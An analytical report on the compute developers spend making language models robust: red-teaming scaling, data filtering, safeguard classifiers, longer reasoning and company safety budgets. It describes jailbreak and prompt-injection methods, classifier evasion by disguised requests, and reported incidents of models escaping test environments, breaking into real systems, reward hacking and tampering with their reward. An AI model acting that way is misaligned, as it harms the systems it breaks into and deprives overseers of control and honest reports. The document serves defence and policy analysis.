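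Developers have begun to report tests against both fixed and adaptive attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier OpenAI models. Half of them come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, to check that the model had not just learned to recognise one attacker's style. A separate test uses attackers that respond to Astra's answers over several turns. OpenAI plots the results against the number of attempts n, and Astra passes only if it withstands all n. The second test is more useful for deciding how much compute to use for defence, because it shows how quickly protection declines as the attacker makes more attempts.

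A single refusal rate doesn't show how likely an attacker is to succeed after repeated attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have about even odds of at least one success in eight attempts. Neither result includes the safeguard classifiers that OpenAI runs alongside the model, which make a real attack harder.

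### Red teaming and the capability gap

Red teamers carry out the same search on the developer's behalf, and their success depends on how capable they are compared with the target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured this with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The attackers were 22 open models retrained not to refuse to take part. They imitated human red teamers using four methods, such as role play and persuasion, with up to 25 attempts per request.

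More capable models were better attackers and also harder targets. Panfilov and colleagues took scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, as the measure of capability, and converted each score to log-odds. The gap δ is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. The median result across targets was

log-odds of success = 1.73 × δ − 0.79

Under this formula, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. The rate is 68% if the attacker scores 80% on MMLU-Pro and the target 62%, and 9% if the scores are reversed. Panfilov and colleagues treat a human red teamer as an attacker that scores 89.8%. The red teamer would then succeed on about 11% of requests against a target that scores 95%, and on under 1% against one that scores 99%.

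If this forecast holds, human red teamers will find fewer and fewer of the jailbreaks in new models, and developers will have to search for them with models about as capable as the target. That raises the compute needed for defence, because an attacking model as large as the target takes about as much compute per token to run. A new open model that is much better than earlier ones also makes existing chatbots easier to attack, so developers would have to retest them.

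The forecast is less certain than the formula makes it look. It assumes that attack methods stay the same and that a multiple-choice score is a good proxy for a person's skill at manipulation. People also reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, which the four methods don't do. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the fit. They suspect that Meta had trained the three Llama 2 models to refuse too readily and had used adversarial training on the fourth, Llama 3 8B. They add that the compute used for safety training might predict robustness better than a capability score, but that developers rarely disclose it.

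Evidence from leading commercial models suggests the opposite. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before and after release, compared these models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that capability explains only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort and resources a company puts into its defences.

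Both findings can be true. Panfilov and colleagues compared models that ranged from very weak to very strong, and held the attackers' skill fixed within each pair. AISI's models were all fairly capable, so differences in the effort put into defences could easily outweigh differences in capability. AISI's comparison is closer to the situation of a company deciding how much of its next leading model's training compute to devote to safety, and it gives little reason to expect that greater capability will bring robustness without extra work on defences.

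### Expert hours per jailbreak

AISI also measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a range of harmful requests. It has found one in every system it has tested, but the time varies widely.

| System | Kind of misuse | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Another, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
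| One model in 2025 | Biological | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |

For the first system, the red teamer only had to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak, while the second required a new one. The effort needed rose about fortyfold, and AISI links such progress to extra safety training, more monitoring and faster repair of the jailbreaks that testers find. The third and fourth rows, from a talk by AISI's red-team leader (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*), show that this progress was narrow, since the developer had protected the model well against biological misuse but hardly at all against other misuse.

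The figures for 2026 are in the same range. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked. According to the security company Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before release, some of them within hours. OpenAI's automated search for such jailbreaks in that model took more than 700,000 chip-hours.

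At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work cost $1,400, about a million times the price of the 521-TFLOP attack on Tulu 3. That attack gets a harmful answer from a small model about half the time, whereas the expert's universal jailbreak gets harmful answers across a whole subject from a heavily defended system and can be reused until the developer finds and blocks it. If it is used for a thousand harmful requests, the expert work costs $1.40 per request.

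AISI expects a novice attacker to take far longer than its testers did. The testers also had help that outsiders lack. In one collaboration, OpenAI let them read its safety monitors' reasoning, try unreleased safeguards and switch some protections off to test the others one at a time.

However, expert hours don't account for the compute used in an attack. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a model that refused a request for a dangerous recipe until AISI's testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. In February 2026, AISI introduced a fully automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers with tools like this can use compute in place of scarce experts, which makes expert hours a poorer measure of the effort a jailbreak takes.

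## Data filtering, safeguard classifiers and longer reasoning as alternatives

Developers can make attacks harder without adversarial training by removing dangerous material from the training data, screening conversations with a second model, or letting the model reason for longer before it answers. How much compute they should devote to adversarial training depends on how much protection the same compute would provide through these other methods.

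### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A model trained to refuse questions about biological weapons may still contain the information needed to answer them. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and fine-tune them until the model stops refusing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that post-training safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. They instead filtered the pretraining text to try to keep the model from learning the information.

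They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with a filter and some without. The full filter has two stages:

1. A list of 6,178 technical terms. A document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training data, as about 92% of documents do.
2. A small text classifier, which reads the remaining documents and removes those that look dangerous.

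Building this filter and running it on all the text took 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% of the 3.1 × 10²² FLOP used for training. A version that used the classifier only on the last 50 billion tokens took 0.61%.

About 70% of the filter's compute went into building it, mostly for a large language model to write and label example documents. A developer can reuse the finished filter on the next model. The other 30% grows with the amount of text but not with the size of the model, so filtering's share of pretraining compute should fall as models get larger. The hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters would be trained on 60 times as much text, and filtering that text would take about 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.005% of the model's pretraining compute. Ten filters for ten subjects would take about 0.05%.

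Filtering used 80 chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training one model. Measured in chip-hours, the filter therefore took 18% as much compute as training, instead of 0.83%. The share is higher because the chips ran at less than 1% of their rated speed during filtering. Better engineering could probably remove most of the difference. Even without it, the same filter would take only about 0.25% of the chip-hours of the hypothetical model's pretraining run, if the chips ran at the same speeds as here in both jobs.

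O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions on subjects close to bioweapons but not hazardous in themselves. The unfiltered model got 43% right. A model trained with the strictest filter, which removes every document with two or more listed terms, got 35%. In a harder format that doesn't show the model the list of options, the score fell from 36% to 24%, about the same as guessing. The average score on four tests of general ability barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%. However, the strict filter removes more than 8% of documents, and about half of the test documents it flagged were harmless.

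The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods survived. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activations on harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models.

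An attack of 10,000 steps is small in absolute terms. It took two chips about 17 hours, which would cost around $70 at $2 per chip-hour, and used about 0.04% of the compute that trained the model. An attacker could easily afford to continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good fine-tuning data would be harder to obtain than compute, since the papers and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to assemble. If so, filtering protects a model mainly by making the attacker collect expert data, and figures for attack compute will understate the value of filtering.

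Filtering fails when the attacker supplies the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular biology paper. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work better together, but no combination resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This weakness may matter less in practice, because an attacker who already has the right papers needs the model less. Because filtered models can use supplied text, the developer of a closed model can also give vetted biologists a version that looks up the filtered material.

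### Behaviour and skills are harder to filter

Filtering seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. Two teams had earlier pretrained small models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety fine-tuning, these models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models from one of these teams, Maini and colleagues, and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest that a model can pick up insults or a willingness to comply from almost any text, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from few documents. A model may also need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

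O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the training data. Adding the altered papers gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the bioweapons questions.

Hacking appears to be an intermediate case. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot reported that a version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks in its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version, trained on filtered data, solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The new training therefore added 57 points, and filtering removed about a sixth of that gain.

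Each task allowed three attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, filtering would have raised the average number of attempts per success from about 1.8 to 2.4, which is a very small obstacle. An attacker could instead download DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

Moonshot's data filtering probably started too late and removed too little to have a larger effect. According to Maier (2026), *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company removed security material from the reinforcement learning tasks and from the data for mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training. The model builds on K3, which had already been pretrained. Moonshot also kept general coding tasks. Much of what a model needs to write an exploit is ordinary programming skill, and removing that skill would have ruined the product.

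The released model remains very capable at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks. Moonshot has not disclosed how much compute the filtering took, but leaving out data takes little. The loss of capability is the larger part of the safety tax.

### Screening conversations with classifiers

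A safeguard classifier blocks harmful exchanges without changing the main model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier checks the reply as the model generates it and can stop it partway. Both classifiers learn from synthetic examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written description of what is and isn't allowed. To cover a new threat, the developer edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

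The 2025 system added 23% to the compute for serving users and refused 0.38% of their queries. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the added compute in three steps.

They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each reply together with the prompt. Attackers had been getting past the old system by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or having the model disguise its answer, and both tricks are easier to spot when the classifier can read the whole exchange. The new classifier used 50% more compute than the old system.

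They then added a smaller classifier in front, which takes about a third as much compute to run. It checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious 10% or so to the larger classifier. Together, the two use about 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on every exchange. Newer base models and a more efficient pipeline reduced this further.

The last step was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the main model already computes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe takes about 377,000 FLOP per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes 8 billion FLOP per token, about 21,000 times as much. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final decision combines both scores.

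Red teamers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Compute, relative to the old system | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Jailbreaks per million queries | Users' queries refused |
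|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% |

The evidence for the saving in compute is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in robustness. At the old system's rate, red teamers would find three or four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 queries on average, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards for red teamers changed over time. Still, the large saving brought no obvious loss of protection.

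Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the newest system. They found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, and none that answered all eight questions at half the detail. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort. All the figures apply only to the weapons subjects in the constitution. A developer who also wants to block fraud or malware has to extend the training data, and the system may then refuse more legitimate requests, because security engineers ask many of the same questions as attackers.

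Classifiers can also make a successful jailbreak less useful. To avoid detection, attackers have to disguise their requests and the model's replies, which makes the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce performance less.

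### Converting inference overhead into training compute

The compute for a classifier recurs with every query, so a small percentage can add up to more than the whole of a model's safety training. By the rules of thumb for FLOP, a model with N parameters takes 6ND to pretrain on D tokens and 2NT to process T tokens for users over its lifetime. If a classifier adds a fraction h to the compute for serving users, its lifetime compute as a share of pretraining is

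h × 2NT / 6ND = h × T / 3D

The number of parameters cancels out, so only the ratio of tokens served to pretraining tokens matters. With 33 trillion pretraining tokens, a 1% overhead adds up to 1% of pretraining compute once the model has served about 100 trillion tokens.

| Tokens processed over the model's lifetime | Inference compute, relative to pretraining | Lifetime compute of a 1% overhead, as a share of pretraining | The same for a 23% overhead |
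|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 0.1 times | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 100 trillion | 1 time | 1% | 23% |
| 1 quadrillion | 10 times | 10% | 230% |

Developers don't publish how many tokens a model processes before they retire it, so choosing a row requires an assumption. Company spending gives a rough guide. By the earlier estimates, OpenAI spends about ten times as much on inference as on final training runs, as in the bottom row, so a classifier that adds 1% to inference costs would add about 10% of the cost of those runs. Z.ai spends less than half as much on inference as on final runs, so the same overhead would come to only about 0.4% of their cost.

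Cunningham and colleagues report the compute of their newest system only relative to the old one. If the old one added 23%, as the 2025 version did, the new one adds about 0.8%. In the bottom row of the table, this lowers the overhead from 230% of pretraining compute to 8%. The same formula applies to OpenAI's monitoring overhead of roughly 20%, but only for monitored traffic.

The hypothetical developer with 10²⁴ FLOP of safety training uses about 10²⁷ FLOP for inference, so a classifier that adds 1% to inference compute takes 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much as the safety training. Spending that on adversarial training instead would increase the developer's defence compute elevenfold. With the slope of 0.5 from the earlier illustration, attackers would then need about 3.3 times as much compute. The classifier is the better use of the compute if it multiplies the compute attackers need by more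 than 3.3.

A safeguard classifier may well add more robustness than the same compute used for safety training. In AISI's testing, one model took about 30 times as long to jailbreak on biological misuse, where its developer had built strong protections, as on other harmful requests. But those protections need not all have been classifiers, the result is in expert hours rather than compute, and nobody has measured how a chatbot's robustness rises with safety-training compute. The comparison also depends on traffic. At a hundredth of the traffic, the classifier would take only a tenth as much compute as the safety training, and the developer would have little reason to go without it.

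### Letting the model reason for longer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can adjust how many. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more steps make a model harder to attack. The study used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, neither of which was adversarially trained for the tasks tested.

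In many of the experiments, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Some attacks filled the space with many examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model rewrote the text after each failure, up to 25 times. In a more realistic test, the model looked up facts on a web page where the attacker had inserted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED".

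As the model reasoned for longer, the attack success rate often fell towards zero. It sometimes rose at first, perhaps because a model needs a minimum amount of reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, so it makes the model more robust without making it less capable.

Harmful requests were the main exception. Each arithmetic task has one right answer, and any other answer is a failure. It is much less clear whether a reply about plagiarism gives general information or usable help, and human judges often disagree. An attacker can keep rewording a request until answering it no longer clearly breaks the rules, and more reasoning doesn't resolve ambiguity in the rules. Longer reasoning therefore helps least against jailbreaks, the attacks that adversarial training of chatbots mostly targets.

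Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues tested a "think less" attack, which tries to make the model answer with little reasoning. They also speculated about an attack that traps the model in unproductive reasoning, which would raise the developer's costs as well as weaken the defence.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a limit on the reasoning, between 100 and 16,000 tokens. If a model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait," to keep it going, and at the limit they forced it to answer. With the reasoning hidden from the attacker, the results resembled OpenAI's:

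- **Instructions hidden in a document.** One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of them with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest.
- **Attempts to extract a secret from the prompt.** The same model resisted about 60% and 80%.
- **Harmful requests.** Qwen3-8B refused about 70% whatever the limit.

The results reversed when Wu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the unwanted content appeared anywhere in the reasoning. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to hidden instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% at 16,000. Robustness to attempts to extract secrets fell by roughly 60%, and refusals of harmful requests fell by 20 to 40% across the models.

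Wu and colleagues explain this the same way as the success of repeated jailbreak attempts: every extra token of reasoning is another chance for the model to reveal something it should not. If that chance is one in 10,000 per token, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000.

How much harm a model's reasoning can do depends on the attacker's goal. If a secret key appears in visible reasoning, it has leaked even if the final answer omits it. If the attacker wants the model to send an email, the model does no damage by considering it unless it sends the email. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the danger completely, because some models call outside tools while they reason, and attackers can sometimes get a model to repeat its hidden reasoning.

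Longer reasoning would add a lot of defence compute if robustness were its only benefit. Suppose half the hypothetical developer's 10²⁷ FLOP of inference goes to reasoning. Doubling its length would add 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as five pretraining runs. But developers use most reasoning anyway because it gives better answers, so little of it counts as defence compute under the narrow test, which includes only the compute they would save if nobody attacked.

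### Adversarial training makes longer reasoning more useful

Zaremba and colleagues also found that reasoning helped much less against altered images. A version of o1 with vision misclassified 46% of a set of attacked photographs, and 39% with the most reasoning they tried. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest this is because reasoning helps a model follow an instruction such as "ignore the text in the picture" only if the model perceives the picture well enough to apply it. They hypothesize that extra compute at inference helps more when the model's training data resembled the parts of the attacked input, and call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis.

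They tested this on three related models that answer questions about images and differ in how much adversarial training they had. An attacker used gradients to change each image so that the model would output a chosen insult. In half the tests, the prompt told the model to describe only the non-text parts of the image. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps, which is higher when the model is further from producing the insult.

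| Model | Adversarial training | Loss without the instruction | Loss with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE | Image encoder only | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2 | Image encoder and later training | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction strongly protected the most robust model but did not protect the least robust. Each figure averages only two runs, but the gap between the models is far larger than the variation between runs. This experiment tested the instruction rather than the length of the reasoning. In a separate experiment, longer reasoning gave a 20-billion-parameter model little protection until McDonald and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned the part that processes images. Longer reasoning then made the model considerably more robust.

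If the hypothesis also holds for text, each unit of adversarial training helps more when a model reasons at length, so the growth of reasoning models would be a reason to devote more compute to adversarial training. But the direct evidence comes from images, where attacks exploit flaws in perception. Models can usually read jailbreaks in ordinary language without difficulty, so poor perception may not be what limits reasoning there.

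### What remains when the weights are public

The developer of a closed model can combine all four defences. With an open-weight model, anyone who downloads it can run it without the classifier, read its reasoning and cut the reasoning short. They can also fine-tune away much of its adversarial training. Data filtering takes the least compute of the four and is the only one that has withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, so it is the strongest candidate for the first part of an open-weight model's safety budget. For closed models, the case for adversarial training is strongest against jailbreaks that need no rare knowledge and fall outside the subjects a classifier covers, because the alternatives are weakest there.

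| Defence | When the developer pays | Size | Threats it covers | With open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Before release, and again for each new model | 0.03 to 0.3% of pretraining compute for small spam classifiers; unknown for chatbots | Attacks similar to those used in training | Fine-tuning can undo it, often within a few hundred steps |
| Data filtering | Once to build each filter, then once for each set of training text | 0.6 to 0.8% of training compute for a model with 6.9 billion parameters; about 0.005% for the hypothetical large model | Requests that depend on rare technical facts, unless the attacker supplies them | Withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning |
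| Safeguard classifiers | With every query | 23% of inference compute in 2025; perhaps 0.8% in 2026 | Jailbreaks on the subjects in the constitution | The attacker can leave them out |
| Longer reasoning | With every query | In proportion to the length of the reasoning | Hidden instructions and other attacks on clear rules; little effect on harmful requests | The attacker can read the reasoning and shorten it |

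## What developers report spending

Outsiders don't know how much compute goes into making a leading chatbot robust. Developers sometimes publish larger totals, such as the compute for all of a model's post-training or for all of a company's safety work. Robustness work can't have used more compute than these totals, as long as they include the compute used to search for attacks.

### Post-training budgets

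OpenAI published an early breakdown of training compute for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on answers written by people. They then used reinforcement learning to move it towards the answers people preferred. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning 60, together 1.8% of pretraining.

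Little of that 1.8% made the model harder to misuse. The people who rated answers for the training data prioritized helpfulness over harmlessness. The finished model was better at following both harmful and harmless instructions, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when Ouyang and colleagues explicitly asked for it.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported an even smaller share two years later. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips for pretraining, 119,000 for training the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. Post-training was 0.18% of the total of about 2.79 million chip-hours, and cost about $10,000 at $2 an hour.

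Post-training has grown quickly since then, mainly because developers found that reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems makes models much better at reasoning. DeepSeek's next model, R1, started from the pretrained V3 and used another 147,000 chip-hours, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the company reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining compute. If pretraining used about as many chip-hours as it did for V3, that is at least 266,000 chip-hours, more than 50 times what V3 used for post-training.

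| Model | Post-training compute | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 65 petaflop/s-days | GPT-3's pretraining | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 5,000 chip-hours | All of V3's training | 0.18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 147,000 chip-hours | All of V3's training | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Not given in chip-hours | Its pretraining | More than 10% |

Other developers report the same trend but don't give their total training compute, so the share can't be calculated. MiniMax spent three weeks on 512 H800 chips, or about 258,000 chip-hours, on reinforcement learning for its M1 model in 2025. xAI said the reinforcement learning for Grok 4, released that July, was "at pretraining scale".

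All these figures are upper limits on the compute spent on safety fine-tuning, and probably very loose ones, because most post-training is meant to make the model more useful. For R1, only about 8% of the reinforcement learning questions concerned harmlessness, and they came in the later stages, which took 41,000 chip-hours in total. If compute was proportional to the number of questions, harmlessness took at most about 3,300 chip-hours, or 0.1% of the compute for V3 and R1 together. The true figure is probably lower, since a refusal takes fewer tokens than a worked solution to a maths problem. Post-training's share of compute rose almost thirtyfold from V3 to R1, and safety can account for very little of that rise.

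A post-training budget may also leave out the search for attacks. DeepSeek's total for V3 excludes earlier research and trial runs. If the company had spent 20,000 chip-hours looking for jailbreaks beforehand, the reported post-training budget would not include them, even though they would be four times its size. Since the search can take nearly all the compute in adversarial training, these budgets put an upper bound on compute for safety fine-tuning but not on total defence compute.

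### Red-team budgets

Developers often describe red teaming in the system cards they publish with new models, but they usually report hours of work or numbers of conversations rather than compute. The largest compute figure reported so far is 700,000 chip-hours, for OpenAI's automated jailbreak search on GPT-5.6. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $1.4 million.

This search is huge by the standards of the open models. It took 140 times as many chip-hours as all of DeepSeek-V3's post-training, and a quarter as many as all of its training. OpenAI probably used faster chips than the H800, so both ratios would be higher in FLOP. But the search is tiny compared with OpenAI's own budget. It would be about 0.6% of the chip-hours of the hypothetical 10²⁶ FLOP pretraining run, and less than 0.02% of OpenAI's estimated spending on R&D compute in 2025.

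The 700,000 chip-hours OpenAI spent searching for attacks on GPT-5.6 are a lower limit on its defence compute for the model, because they exclude training on those attacks and running the classifiers. The search may not have been enough, since AISI still found universal jailbreaks in the model before its release.

Human red teaming uses far less compute than automated search. Red teamers sent 198,000 queries to Anthropic's newest safeguard classifiers. If each query and its reply totalled 10,000 tokens, and the target was as large as the hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, the queries would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about 2,000 chip-hours if the chips reached 25% of their rated speed, or 11,000 at 5%. OpenAI's automated search took at least 60 times as many chip-hours. The difference in cost is much smaller, because the red teamers' 1,736 hours would cost almost $350,000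 at $200 an hour.

Some of the testing in system cards looks for misbehaviour by the model itself rather than vulnerability to outside attackers. The card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July 2026, describes a behavioural audit of this kind with 3,200 sessions. If each session used 100,000 tokens, the audit would take between 400 and 1,800 chip-hours under the same assumptions. A company could therefore run a much larger audit without noticeably changing its safety share.

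### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how the company divides its research compute. Safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July, as EconoTimes reports, and AI-driven research and development took about 12%. The two shares may overlap, because AI agents can run safety experiments too.

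Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic tracks compute partly because outsiders can check it more easily than most other inputs to AI research. The company also published measures of how much of its research is done by AI and how well it can oversee its AI agents.

Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, or about $770 million a week. If two thirds of that went to R&D, 6% of R&D compute would cost about $30 million a week. OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 cost $1.4 million, less than 5% of that weekly amount. A developer with Anthropic's safety budget could therefore afford many such searches if it chose to spend the money on robustness.

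The 6% also depends on how Anthropic classified work that serves both safety and capability, and EconoTimes gives no breakdown. Westover and Sheffield recommend counting doubtful work as capability research, because they consider it worse to miss capability work than to include too much. A company that wants a high safety share has a reason to count doubtful work as safety research instead.

Whether a company counts safeguard classifiers as safety compute can matter just as much. Dean and Larsen give an example of a possible disclosure, with invented figures, in which capability research takes 64% of a company's compute, other R&D 4% and safeguard classifiers another 4%. The other R&D is 6% of all R&D, the same as Anthropic's safety share. If the company counted its classifiers as well as the other R&D, its safety compute would double from 4% to 8% of all its compute.

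A single week may also be atypical. This one ended four days before the release of Claude Opus 5, when safety testing may have been unusually heavy. It also came before the changes Anthropic made after its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, incidents it first disclosed on 30 July. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which models train) for several weeks and expanded its monitoring of AI agents inside the company.

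A pause like this can raise the safety share even if safety research gets no more compute. Suppose a company uses 100 units of R&D compute, of which 6 go to safety, then stops 20 units of reinforcement learning. If it leaves those chips idle and doesn't count them in the total, the safety share rises from 6% to 7.5%. If it gives all 20 units to safety work, the share rises to 26%. Anthropic has not said what it did with the chips during its pause. It expects its published figures to change if companies agree to slow development together.

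The share of compute counted as safety spending may leave out capability training that a company later discards for safety reasons. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to an imagined reviewer, and had learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic went back to an earlier version and changed the training tasks. If the whole run had lasted 60 days, the discarded days would have made up 5% of its compute.

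Other efforts mainly took people's time. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and reinstated them only after repairs. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy for a time, and some researchers from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. These moves may well have improved safety, but they would hardly change the share of compute spent on robustness.

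Some safety research uses a lot of compute without making any product more robust. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, to study what happens without its protections. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. This is useful evidence about how misbehaviour arises, but none of the compute would count under the narrow test for robustness, because Anthropic would want to prevent such behaviour even if nobody attacked its models.

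Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like the 6%, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Such checks could make the figures more reliable without making much more detail public. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A detailed account of how a company divides its research compute could raise the same objection.

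### OpenAI's monitoring overhead and training pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI reported that new safety monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute needed for the work it covered. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes two events that led to the change. In July, models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, the unreleased Astra model did so well in tests that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework.

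Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. It works in several stages and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The 20% overhead is an average and varies considerably between tasks. OpenAI told customers it would not charge them for the overhead.

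How much this adds to the safety share depends on how much of OpenAI's compute the monitoring covers. If the monitoring covers a fraction m of R&D compute, it uses 0.2m / (1 + 0.2m) of the new total.

| Share of R&D compute monitored | Monitoring as a share of the new R&D total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
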